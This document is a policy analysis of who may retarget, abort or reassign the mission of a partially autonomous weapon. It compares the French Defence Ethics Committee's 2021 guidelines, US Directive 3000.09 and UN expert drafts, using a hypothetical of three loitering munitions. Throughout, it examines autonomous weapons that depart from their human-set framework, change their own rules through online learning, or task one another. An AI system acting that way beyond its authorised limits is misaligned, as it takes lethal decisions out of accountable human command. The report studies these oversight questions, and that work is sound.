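# Who may change or cancel an autonomous weapon's mission

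## What limits have been proposed on changing an autonomous weapon's mission?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Public debate mostly uses the term this way, the news agency AFP noted in Boursorama's *Des machines "imprévisibles" qui décident de tuer* (August 2026). By this definition, such weapons have existed for decades. Laurent Gisel, who heads the unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave the example of missile defences on warships in an interview, Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026). The system detects an incoming missile and fires, and the crew supervises without approving each shot. He worries more about the spread of offensive weapons that search for targets. Loitering munitions, for example, can stay in the air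 while they search for an enemy radar and then dive on it.

When a weapon searches for its target, the situation can change between launch and attack. Soldiers may surrender, or a more valuable target may appear near the one the commander had in mind. A targeted radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use, which is Gisel's concern about these munitions. A person or a piece of software then determines whether the mission changes. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In November 2026, the parties to that treaty gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

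France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French armed forces minister, proposed a set of limits in 2021. Most of them depend on two terms. The chain of command is the line of people, from political leaders to the unit in the field, through whom lawful orders pass. The employment framework is the set of terms that command fixes before a mission: the target, the limits of area and time, the constraints, and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how a force may fire).

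### An example with three weapons

Suppose a commander sends three loitering munitions, A, B and C, to find and attack air-defence radars. The employment framework allows them to attack any such radar inside a mapped area and ends the mission after one hour. The commander has also added a constraint, such as a ban on strikes within a set distance of a hospital. Nobody has assigned them specific radars, because nobody knows yet where the radars are.

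At least five things can then happen that people tend to lump together as "changing the mission":

- Weapon A is heading for one radar when its sensors pick up another, inside the area and within the hour.
- Weapon A detects a missile launcher, which may be a lawful and valuable target but is not a radar.
- A radar drives out of the area, or the hour runs out while one radar is still working.
- The commander learns that civilians are sheltering beside a radar, and the attack has to stop.
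- Weapon A runs low on fuel and passes the radar it was tracking to weapon B.

Retargeting means giving a weapon a different target after its mission has begun. Switching to the other radar or to the launcher would both count, but the commander who approved radars as a kind of target has in effect already accepted an attack on the other radar, whereas nobody has accepted an attack on the launcher. Following a radar across the boundary keeps the kind of target but changes the limits, so the weapon may end up over people whose presence nobody considered before launch. Calling off the strike is an abort, which means stopping an attack or a mission before the weapon takes effect. Handing the task from A to B is task reassignment, which means moving a task from one weapon to another during a mission. The target and area stay the same, but B may approach from another side or carry a different sensor,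 so the change is not obviously neutral.

The chain of command can approve a change to the weapon's mission at two different times. Validation is explicit approval of a change before it takes effect. Pre-authorisation is approval, given before launch, of actions the weapon may take later if stated conditions arise. The French text covers validation at length but pre-authorisation very little, which makes several of its passages unclear.

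### Who asked for the opinion, and what weight it has

On 10 January 2020, Florence Parly, then the French minister of the armed forces, requested an opinion on "autonomous lethal weapon systems". The Defense Ethics Committee answered with its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, dated 29 April 2021. The minister had nominated all eighteen members of the committee. They included a former chief of the defence staff, a former army chief of staff, an engineer from the national aerospace research centre, a neurologist and a historian. Their chairman, Bernard Pêcheur, came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The committee wrote a framework for judging any such weapon rather than examining weapons case by case. It contains six principles and 25 guidelines, numbered G1 to G25 in the English version.

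The committee's opinions and recommendations inform political and military authorities but do not by themselves bind the French forces. According to ActuIA, the ministry first announced that it would study the opinion carefully and that the minister would comment once her departments had absorbed the conclusions. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, a commentary from the time, ended with the minister's response still open. The same ministry announcement condemned weapons able to change their rules for lethal force beyond the framework first set for them, which is close to the committee's definition of what France should refuse. The ministry therefore already shared the committee's outer limit, but it had promised nothing about the guidelines for weapons within that limit. The committee wanted its text updated as technology and doctrine changed, and in 2025 it returned to the wider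 subject with an opinion on AI and defence.

### The line between the two kinds of weapon

The committee used the term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) only for fully autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are programmed to be able to change their own rules of operation, particularly on engaging targets, "beyond a determined framework of use", and that can compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by human command. The committee held that France should refuse to use, make or export such weapons for constitutional, legal and ethical reasons, including that they would break the chain of command.

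Any weapon below that line that still has real decision functions is a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS). Command first assesses the situation and may then, under its own responsibility, assign the weapon tasks in critical functions such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets, subject to conditions and to limits of time and space. The definition also requires technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and keep command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report. The opinion excludes remotely piloted drones and simple automatic devices, such as a sea mine that reacts to a passing warship, but it covers cyber weapons that can kill.

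Weapons A, B and C would be PALWS, provided they have those safeguards. In the broader usage they would simply be autonomous weapons. Usage varied even within France. The Assemblée nationale's 2020 report on the subject used "LAWS" for weapons that can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment, which A, B and C can do. A French promise to renounce "LAWS" therefore means very different things depending on whose definition the speaker is using.

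Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, asked in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) whether France was rejecting something nobody ever wanted and thereby legitimising the more realistic category. He called the concern legitimate but replied that the word "autonomous" pushes people into a yes-or-no choice, while in practice engineers add autonomy by degrees, and that naming a middle category makes it possible to set conditions for it. He listed loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, along with the American drone warship Sea Hunter, as existing weapons that could belong in this category. His reply is fair, but France gives up nothing today by refusing LAWS, since by the committee's own account such weapons did not yet exist. Any restraint the committee's opinion places on existing weapons must therefore come from its guidelines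 on PALWS. L'Usine Digitale also presented the opinion as a conditional approval, in an article headlined *Le Comité d'éthique de la défense approuve sous conditions les armes létales*.

Drawing the line at a weapon "changing its own rules" also raises a conceptual problem. The committee insisted that no machine sets its own rules in the philosophical sense, because people write the rules in its software, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". A footnote adds that some experts consider a weapon that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because a human must have programmed the modification. If they are right, the weapon always follows its program, so checking whether it does is not enough to draw the line. The committee therefore required that the distinction also rest on safeguards: devices, technical certification, and design measures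 that do not depend on users behaving well.

The case for PALWS differs between the English and French versions of the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). In the English text, refusal should not extend to PALWS because their autonomy is limited *and* their use remains under the control of the chain of command. The French original has *ou* ("or") instead of "and", so a weapon with very wide autonomy might still be acceptable as long as command controls its use. The English is probably closer to what the committee's members meant, because the formal definition requires both limits and safeguards, but the discrepancy is in the sentence that explains why PALWS are acceptable.

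### Changing targets and leaving the framework: G5 to G7

Under Guideline G5, command should systematically evaluate the consequences of lethal actions by a PALWS. The guideline also states that once a mission is under way, only the chain of command has the authority "to change the targets" or "to cancel the mission". The committee linked this to the accountability of military leaders, under the president and the government, for every use of armed force. In the example, weapon A may not attack the missile launcher until someone in the chain of command orders the change.

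G5 does not specify who that person is or what rank they must hold. In the paragraphs that follow, the committee confirmed that the principle of subsidiarity still applies, meaning that lower levels decide what they can. But it noted that higher levels want more control over such technically complex weapons, and it left command to set the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context. A captain with a radio link to the three weapons could therefore be "the chain of command" for one mission, and a general for another.

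The word "targets" in G5 is harder to interpret because the French original, *objectifs*, can mean either the things a weapon is to hit or the aims of its mission. Either reading fits the sentence, but an operator would have a quite different weapon under each. If G5 refers to individual targets, weapon A may not switch from one radar to the other without an order, even though the commander's approval covers both. If it refers to the mission's aims, A may choose freely among radars, and the guideline applies only when somebody wants A to attack launchers, or perhaps to stop attacking and only observe.

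The phrase "cancel the mission" leaves some cases unclear. In the example, the commander wants to spare one radar with civilians beside it while the weapon continues searching for others. This doesn't cancel the mission and isn't quite a change of targets, but presumably the committee would have said that command may do it. A harder case is a weapon whose software breaks off an attack without an order because the sensor data has become doubtful. Under a strict reading of G5, only the chain of command could make that decision, at least where breaking off ends the mission. But elsewhere in the opinion the members listed self-destruction after a loss of communication among the acceptable means of control. Self-destruction ends a mission without a new order, so they can hardly have meant that every ending needs a live command.

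Under G6, command should define an employment framework for each mission, and a PALWS should never operate without one. Nor should it have "the capacity to depart from it" unless the chain of command intervenes. The word "capacity" means that the guideline applies to the designer as well as the user. Weapon A would fall short if it were technically able to follow a radar over the boundary unasked, even if it behaved well during the mission. The opening of the French original is firmer, making it "imperative" that command set the framework, where the English has "should".

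G6 lists the elements of a framework but sets no limit on how broad they can be. A framework covering a small area for one hour would satisfy it, but so would one covering half a country for a month, as long as command wrote the limits down. A commander who writes "air-defence radars" as the target lets the weapon choose between two radars. If the commander writes "air-defence equipment" instead, A could also attack the launcher without departing from the framework. This is probably the largest gap in the scheme, since G7 and G8 also use the framework as their standard, and a commander can satisfy all three more easily by writing a looser one.

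G7 requires that the chain of command receive an alert and explicitly validate any new employment framework, however urgent the situation. The English translation loosely renders the opening as "In any urgent operational situation", which a reader could take to mean a special procedure for emergencies, but the French original says *quelle que soit l'urgence*, "however urgent the situation". If a radar is two minutes from leaving the area, command has two minutes to approve a larger area, and without approval weapon A lets the radar go. The committee granted that a PALWS able to adapt to urgent situations has a tactical advantage, but judged that the same ability carries a risk of drifting away from doctrine.

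It is uncertain whether pre-authorisation could satisfy G7. A commander might approve two areas before launch, with the second to apply only if a radar crosses into it. This is arguably a single conditional framework, since the definition of a PALWS lets command assign tasks "under conditions". But where the French text repeats G7 next to its explanation, it refers to validating the use of a new framework *prévu* for a PALWS, meaning planned or provided for. Under that wording, even a framework that staff prepared in advance would need explicit approval when the weapon switches to it.

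### Weapons that task other weapons, and weapons that learn: G8 and G9

Under G8, one PALWS should be unable to give another a mission outside the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it beforehand. If weapon A passes its target, a radar, to weapon B, G8 requires no approval because the target is still a radar and the area and time are unchanged. G8 would require approval if A sent B to attack the launcher.

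G5 and G8 conflict if A's request redirects B from a radar it was already heading for, because a machine has then changed B's target. Under a strict reading of G5, only the chain of command may do that, but the plain reading of G8 allows the hand-over because nothing has left the framework.

The looser reading of G5 has the better case, so "targets" most likely means the target as the framework describes it. The definition of a PALWS expressly lets command assign identification and engagement to the weapon, which would be pointless if each choice between two radars needed an order. The strict reading would also make G8 almost redundant. Jeangène Vilmer's summary of the limits includes no separate ban on switching targets: people set the rules for each mission, including the target, the weapon may not change those rules, and it may not pass on a mission that departs from them unless human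 command validates it. The strict reading does have some support, because G5 contains no exception for targets of an approved kind, and its clause on targets would add little to G6 if it covered only departures from the framework. A ministry that wanted the stricter rule could still quote G5.

G8 also does not specify whose framework applies. A, B and C share one, but if A passed its radar to a weapon D from another unit, on a mission with different limits, the task might fit A's framework and violate D's. If D's designers had followed G6, D would then not carry out the task.

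The explanation preceding G8 covers something the guideline does not. The committee wrote that PALWS may carry machine-learning software capable of changing their own rules, or another PALWS's rules, during a mission, and that the chain of command prevails in this case too. If A sent B a lower threshold for what counts as a radar, for example, A would not have assigned B a mission, but B might attack things it would otherwise have left alone. The committee's description is also close to the definition of the weapons France renounces, and only the words "beyond a determined framework" distinguish the two.

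G9 covers online learning, which is machine learning that keeps changing a system's parameters while the system is in use. Parameters are numbers inside a program, set by hand or by training, that help determine what the program does. G9 calls for clearly specified conditions under which a PALWS may learn during a mission and use the result to compute new tasks, but it does not name who should write them. It neither forbids nor permits online learning itself. In its explanation, the committee leans towards keeping learning off-line. Jeangène Vilmer's paraphrase is stricter than the guideline. He wrote that what a weapon learns during a mission should not serve to program new tasks "without human involvement".

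### The means of control, and a limit on command: G17 and G18

Authority to cancel a mission is of little use without a means of cancelling it. G17 calls for mechanisms that keep the use of a PALWS under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The French condition, *si c'est opportun*, is closer to "where appropriate", but both versions make the deactivation system optional. The committee considered a device that disables the weapon after an incident to be of major importance, but only one of several solutions, and it wanted designers to have solid grounds for choosing it. The other means it lists include constant communication, tracking of the weapon's position, a device for interrupting a manoeuvre or recalling the weapon to base, and orders confirmed through two different channels.

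An appendix of questions for the legal review of new weapons includes one that G5 does not address, which is up to what stage the chain of command should be able to cancel the weapon's action. Cancelling may be impossible once a munition is in its final dive. Under G5, which applies to the commander of A, B and C, only command may decide to cancel. How long command can still do so depends on answers that engineers and lawyers gave years earlier.

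Under G18, command may legitimately modify an assigned mission, but changing the weapon's "field of employment" requires a regulated technical and operational process. The opinion does not define "field of employment" (*domaine d'emploi*), which is distinct from the "employment framework" (*cadre d'emploi*) of G6. Since G18 is mainly about qualification, the formal testing by which a military establishes that a critical function does what it should, "field of employment" most plausibly means the range of uses for which the weapon has passed its tests.

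On that reading, an order from the chain of command is enough to let the weapons attack the launcher if they have qualified against both radars and launchers and the commander merely left launchers out of this mission. If they have qualified only against radars, an order is not enough, however senior the officer who gives it, because nobody has established how the weapon performs against launchers. The same would hold for sending a weapon that passed its tests only over open sea into a town. G18 makes this limit clear, since G5 to G8 could otherwise be read as allowing any change that command approves.

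### The exception in paragraph 55

In paragraph 55, the committee allowed a possible exception to these limits. While explaining how a LAWS differs from a PALWS, it conceded that overriding the specifications may bring an operational advantage in exceptional cases, and that this could then be "an acceptable option to military command in certain circumstances". The committee did not say in that sentence who would do the overriding.

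The passage is fairly harmless if it means that command goes beyond the framework. For example, when the hour runs out and one radar still threatens approaching aircraft, the commander might give weapon A ten more minutes. G7 already provides for that through explicit validation of a new framework. But the passage is about software built to be able to go beyond the framework, so it could also mean that the weapon does so itself and command welcomes the result. G6 rules this out, since a PALWS should not be able to go beyond its framework.

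The word "specifications" is also ambiguous. The committee used it in the same paragraph to explain the limits of the mission, but the French *cahier des charges* usually means the document setting out what a product must do. G7 covers overriding the limits of one mission, but overriding the requirements to which engineers built and tested the weapon would be subject to G18, whose regulated process cannot be completed in an hour.

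The committee next wrote that the dividing line between a PALWS and a LAWS must "therefore" rest on technical or organisational safeguards. The "therefore" makes sense if the members meant that commanders will sometimes be tempted to let a weapon exceed its limits because they benefit from it, so their restraint alone cannot separate the two categories. The committee could have added that command may never accept an overrun it did not order, but it did not.

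## Do governments' rules contain these limits?

The French committee could only advise its minister. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). In January 2023 the department replaced it with a longer directive under the same number and title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions apply to the design, testing and use of such weapons across the US armed forces, so American officers and engineers have to follow them. Neither version covers cyber weapons, which the French opinion includes if they can kill.

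At the UN, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible international instrument. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, has clauses on what states "should" do about the chain of command, changes to a mission, and deactivation. The experts kept revising the draft until September 2026.

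| | French committee, 2021 | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may change targets? | Only the chain of command | Silent on who; weapon needs operator input to continue past the intended time | Silent on who; weapon needs operator input to continue past the intended time, area or other constraints | No significant change to mission parameters by the system "without human intervention" |
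| Who may abort? | Only the chain of command may cancel the mission | Trained operators; the weapon itself if it cannot keep to the intended time | Trained operators; the weapon itself if it cannot keep to its limits | Silent on who; timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
| May weapons task each other? | Not outside the initial framework without validation | Silent | Silent | Silent |
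| What happens when contact is lost? | Self-destruction is one acceptable means of control | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms may not select new targets | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Changing the targets

The main American clause concerns what a weapon does when it reaches its limits. The 2023 version requires testing and training to provide confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other relevant constraints that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, so weapon A could have followed a radar out of the mapped area without violating this particular clause, as long as it struck within the hour, whereas under the 2023 version it would have to stop or obtain the operator's input.

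The Pentagon also changed the sentence that introduces the clause. In 2012, the testing and training measures were supposed to "ensure" this behaviour, but since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" in it. The new wording is probably more realistic about what testing can establish, but it also sets a lower standard.

Neither version has a counterpart to the French rule that only the chain of command may change the targets. If weapon A attacked the missile launcher without an order, the Americans would call the attack an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend as a target. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels. The Pentagon therefore treats an unwanted change of target as a problem of reliability, while the French committee treats it as a problem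 of authority. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions when the weapon makes a choice that its commander would have approved. Weapon A would still have violated G5, because nobody gave the order, but whether it had failed by the American standard would depend on how broadly one reads the commander's intentions.

The directive and G7 also differ on who can let the weapon continue. G7 leaves that decision to the chain of command, while the directive leaves it to the operator. It defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which could be a junior soldier at a control station. The difference may be small in practice, because American operators must follow rules of engagement that come from their commanders, and the French committee let command decide how far down to delegate. But the directive itself does not require the operator to consult a superior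 before letting weapon A cross the boundary.

The Pentagon has a stricter control on retargeting, which applies years before any mission. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Weapons A, B and C may attack any air-defence radar in their area, so they count as autonomous. Three senior officials would have to approve them before formal development and again before the forces received them. A munition that an operator sends against one chosen radar can skip this review, but only if it has no mode in which it is intended to select targets itself. Letting it switch between radars would therefore bring it under review. The main exemptions for autonomous weapons are for supervised defences against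 fast or massed attacks, provided they engage only equipment, and for systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Approval also limits what commanders can do later, because they must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its design, testing and approval. A modified version needs a new review if its intended targets fall outside the earlier approval. This resembles the distinction in G18 between modifying a mission and changing the uses for which a weapon has qualified. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, whereas G7 makes no exception for urgency. The two rules apply at different stages, so a waiver would not by itself free a weapon from the limits of a particular mission.

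Under the UN draft of December 2025, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The draft does not define mission parameters, but they are presumably the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements listed in the preceding clause. On that reading, weapon A could switch from one radar to another, because both belong to the approved type, but it could not switch to the launcher. It might be allowed to follow a radar fifty metres over the boundary if a state considers that distance insignificant. The French guidelines make no exception for insignificant changes. "Human intervention" is also a looser requirement than validation by the chain of command, because the draft does not specify who must intervene or whether they must do so after launch. A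 separate clause does require a responsible chain of command and control over the operation as a whole.

How much choice a commander can safely leave to software depends on the type of target approved. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A commander's approval of "military radars" is likely to remain sound throughout the weapon's search, but an approval of "vehicles carrying soldiers" may become unlawful during it. Earlier UN drafts contained the ICRC's restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

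### Calling off an attack

The French text left it uncertain whether a weapon may break off an attack without an order, but the Pentagon requires this in some cases. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended limits must end the engagement unless it obtains new input. The clause covers an engagement rather than a mission, so weapon A could give up on one radar and keep searching for others. This avoids most of the conflict with G5, which reserves the power to cancel "the mission".

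Both versions of the directive require controls that give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The 2023 version adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither requirement specifies a rank or reserves the decision for commanders. That may be an advantage when civilians appear beside a radar, because the person who sees them first can stop the weapon.

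The directive is less clear about whether an operator must always be able to stop an attack in progress. It defines "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons as those whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, but these are only one type of autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could therefore approve a weapon that its operators know how to deactivate in principle but cannot reach once it is in the air. Such a weapon would normally have to pass the senior review, where officials check that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not set a minimum level.

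The UN draft is weaker on this point. Under it, states should ensure that weapons can be deactivated in good time "and/or" that they contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a timer that destroys weapon A at the end of its hour would satisfy the clause. It would limit how long the weapon is dangerous, but it would not protect people who shelter beside the radar in the twentieth minute.

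During the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegations discussed wording that would have required more. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, records a proposal that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where an incoming threat arrives within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. The objection is strong for air defence but much weaker for loitering munitions that search for an hour. A rule could treat the two differently, but the delegates would then have had to agree on where to draw the line.

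### Losing contact

The 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, to be designed so that if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected. For example, if an operator had chosen one radar as the target and jamming then cut the link, the drone had to be designed not to choose others.

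The Pentagon left this rule out in 2023, but the practical effect is probably smaller than it looks. Even in 2012, the rule was a condition for skipping the senior review, and officials could approve a weapon that did not meet it. Under the 2023 text, a weapon skips the review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act as an autonomous weapon. A drone meant to select its own targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it would still go to senior officials unless another exemption applied. The change did remove a plain instruction to designers, who now have to work out from definitions what a drone should do under jamming.

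The old rule would not have covered weapons A, B and C anyway, because their commander never selected particular radars. For these weapons, the directive's clause on limits determines what happens when contact is lost. If weapon A cannot stay within its time or area limits and cannot reach an operator for further input, it must terminate the engagement. While it stays within those limits, the directive does not require it to stop just because it has lost contact. The Pentagon lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure" and wants designers to reduce the consequences. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

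The UN draft does not specifically address contact either. Its self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms would work without a link, but a state could instead rely on deactivation by a person, which may fail when jamming begins.

### Weapons that task other weapons

Of these texts, only the French opinion has a rule on one weapon giving another a mission. The American directive mentions networks when it exempts certain supervised defences from senior review. It also requires testers to look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only in operation. That could include behaviour that arises when several weapons work together, but the directive neither gives nor denies a weapon the authority to assign a task.

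The limits on the weapon that receives the task still provide some protection. If weapon A sent weapon B to attack the launcher, B would have to stay within its own commander's intentions. If its designers had built those intentions into its limits, B would have to reject the task or refer it to an operator. Unlike G8, the French guideline also applies to A, which should be unable to give such a task. This matters if B's limits are looser than A's or if B accepts A's instructions without checking them.

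The UN draft is harder to apply because it characterises an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components. If A, B and C form one system, passing a radar from A to B is internal, and the clause on mission parameters applies only when the group significantly changes its mission. If A instead changes the mission of weapon D, which belongs to another unit and a separate system, the clause on a literal reading doesn't cover this case, because it covers changes "by the system" to its own parameters. The experts may not have intended this gap, and a few words about changes that one system makes to another would close it.

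### American policy since 2023

The directive may soon change. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require the armed forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

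This would reverse the order in G7, because under monitoring the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it. But the chapter describes a possible future and gives nobody new powers today. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not provide.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with a directive written to regulate weapons that do, unless the official meant only software that supports commanders' decisions. The Pentagon had announced new AI tools of that kind on the day of the report.

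According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, a presidential national security memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed a revision, so the 2023 clauses may not be the final American position. An update could be fairly modest. Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the existing definitions need updating rather than replacing. But even a small change to the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon would matter for retargeting, because that definition determines which weapons senior officials have to review.

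The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for submitting a commander's name to the president and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Creating the command requires legislation, although according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. If it sends its own weapons into combat, someone will need to decide whether the new command or the regional commander running the operation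 approves a change of target, which is unclear from the memo as reported.

### How much control other governments accept

French diplomats have argued at the UN since 2021 for a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others. The UN draft of December 2025 has roughly this structure. At the September 2026 session, the ICRC's representative named France, Switzerland and Ireland among the states that held that the law of war does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

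A commander could meet that standard by setting a narrow target type, a small area and a short time limit. The standard fits the committee's acceptance of partially autonomous weapons, but it omits the committee's demand that command approve every departure from the framework. The French guidelines on changing and cancelling missions are therefore more specific than the legal position that France shared with other states in Geneva.

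The United Kingdom put most weight on human judgement. In the same United Nations transcript, its delegate called human mechanisms of control only one part of a broader set of controls that compliance with the law may require. The delegate considered it essential to maintain human judgement in applying the law, and to put that judgement into effect through controls on the weapon and on the manner and environment of its use. This view apparently does not require a person to choose every target or approve every switch between targets, provided that someone has judged the expected effects and the controls keep the weapon within the bounds of that judgement.

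Israel said more directly that people can exercise judgement without supervising a weapon continuously, by designing the system, setting its operating parameters, planning the mission and deciding to activate the weapon. Canada held that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack. None of the three positions rules out pre-authorisation. Greece wanted an appropriate human chain of command and control, which is closer to the French committee's language, but it did not say who could alter a mission.

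Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and wanted clear obligations instead. The ICRC read "can" to mean that a user must be *able* to take the listed measures, even if the user does not take them in every attack. It considered the measures a minimum that already applied to all autonomous weapons, while Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. The measures set no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC acknowledged, and G6 has the same weakness.

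At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law of war but wanted each state to decide the specific forms and methods of that control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia could therefore adopt or reject a rule like G5 without changing its stated position. At the same meeting, China welcomed the experts' report and supported the continued development of rules under the convention. China took no position on targets, aborts or communications in its short statement.

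### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the report's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. People planning an attack have selected a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular formation, but approving only a category and letting the system choose within it does not take the system outside the characterisation. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction. Weapons A, B and C would be LAWS in the UN sense, though not in the French committee's.

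The experts rewrote much of the rest in the final days. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft from 7 July, additional suggestions by the chair and a revised draft from 3 September, all before the final report, so the December wording on mission parameters, learning and deactivation may not have survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final text affirmed the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentioned design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

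These cuts matter for mission changes, even though they do not mention targets. A demand on designers, such as the one in G6, is harder to derive from a text that covers only use. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did and why, would help investigators determine whether weapon A switched targets by itself or on an operator's order.

A statement by Türkiye suggests that delegates were still keeping a clause on mission parameters on the last day. Its delegate said for the record that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is fairly uncontroversial, but self-protection is harder because a weapon that defends itself may fire at something nobody had chosen as a target. On Türkiye's reading, prior authorisation for self-protection would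 cover that shot. Under G5 this is less certain, because it would depend on whether the original framework had included self-defence and against whom.

The agreed text is not binding. According to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the United States and Russia favoured national guidelines over international legal obligations, and the United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise their judgement. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted states to base treaty negotiations on the elements that had survived.

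Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. According to Anews, the two-year compromise also lets the experts recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible. Supporters of firmer limits on changing and cancelling missions will therefore have another chance to write them down by 2028, though a single government can block them because the convention works by consensus.

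## Why should only the chain of command change targets?

Unlike the American and UN texts, G5 allows only the chain of command to change a target. This matters because people outside that chain, such as a technician from the manufacturer or an allied army officer closer to the radars, might have a data link to weapon A. If either sent A to attack the missile launcher, a human would have chosen the target, but that person would not have been acting for the French state.

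The arguments for G5 are based on the constitution, criminal responsibility, the duty to check targets and the information available to a headquarters. All of them give some reason to restrict what a weapon may do by itself, but only some are reasons to leave the decision to the chain of command rather than to any person.

### The constitutional argument

The Defense Ethics Committee relied on a principle that the government must be free to dispose of the armed forces, which it derived from four articles of the French constitution. Article 5 makes the president the guarantor of national independence and territorial integrity, and Article 15 makes the president head of the armed forces. Under Article 20, the government determines national policy and has the armed forces at its disposal. Article 21 makes the prime minister responsible for national defence. Applied to targets, the argument runs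 roughly as follows:

1. The president and the government decide how France uses armed force, and officers act on authority that comes from them.
2. Sending a weapon against a target that nobody in this line has approved is a decision about how France uses armed force.
3. A weapon that picks such a target by itself therefore takes a decision that belongs to the state.
4. So only the chain of command may change the target.

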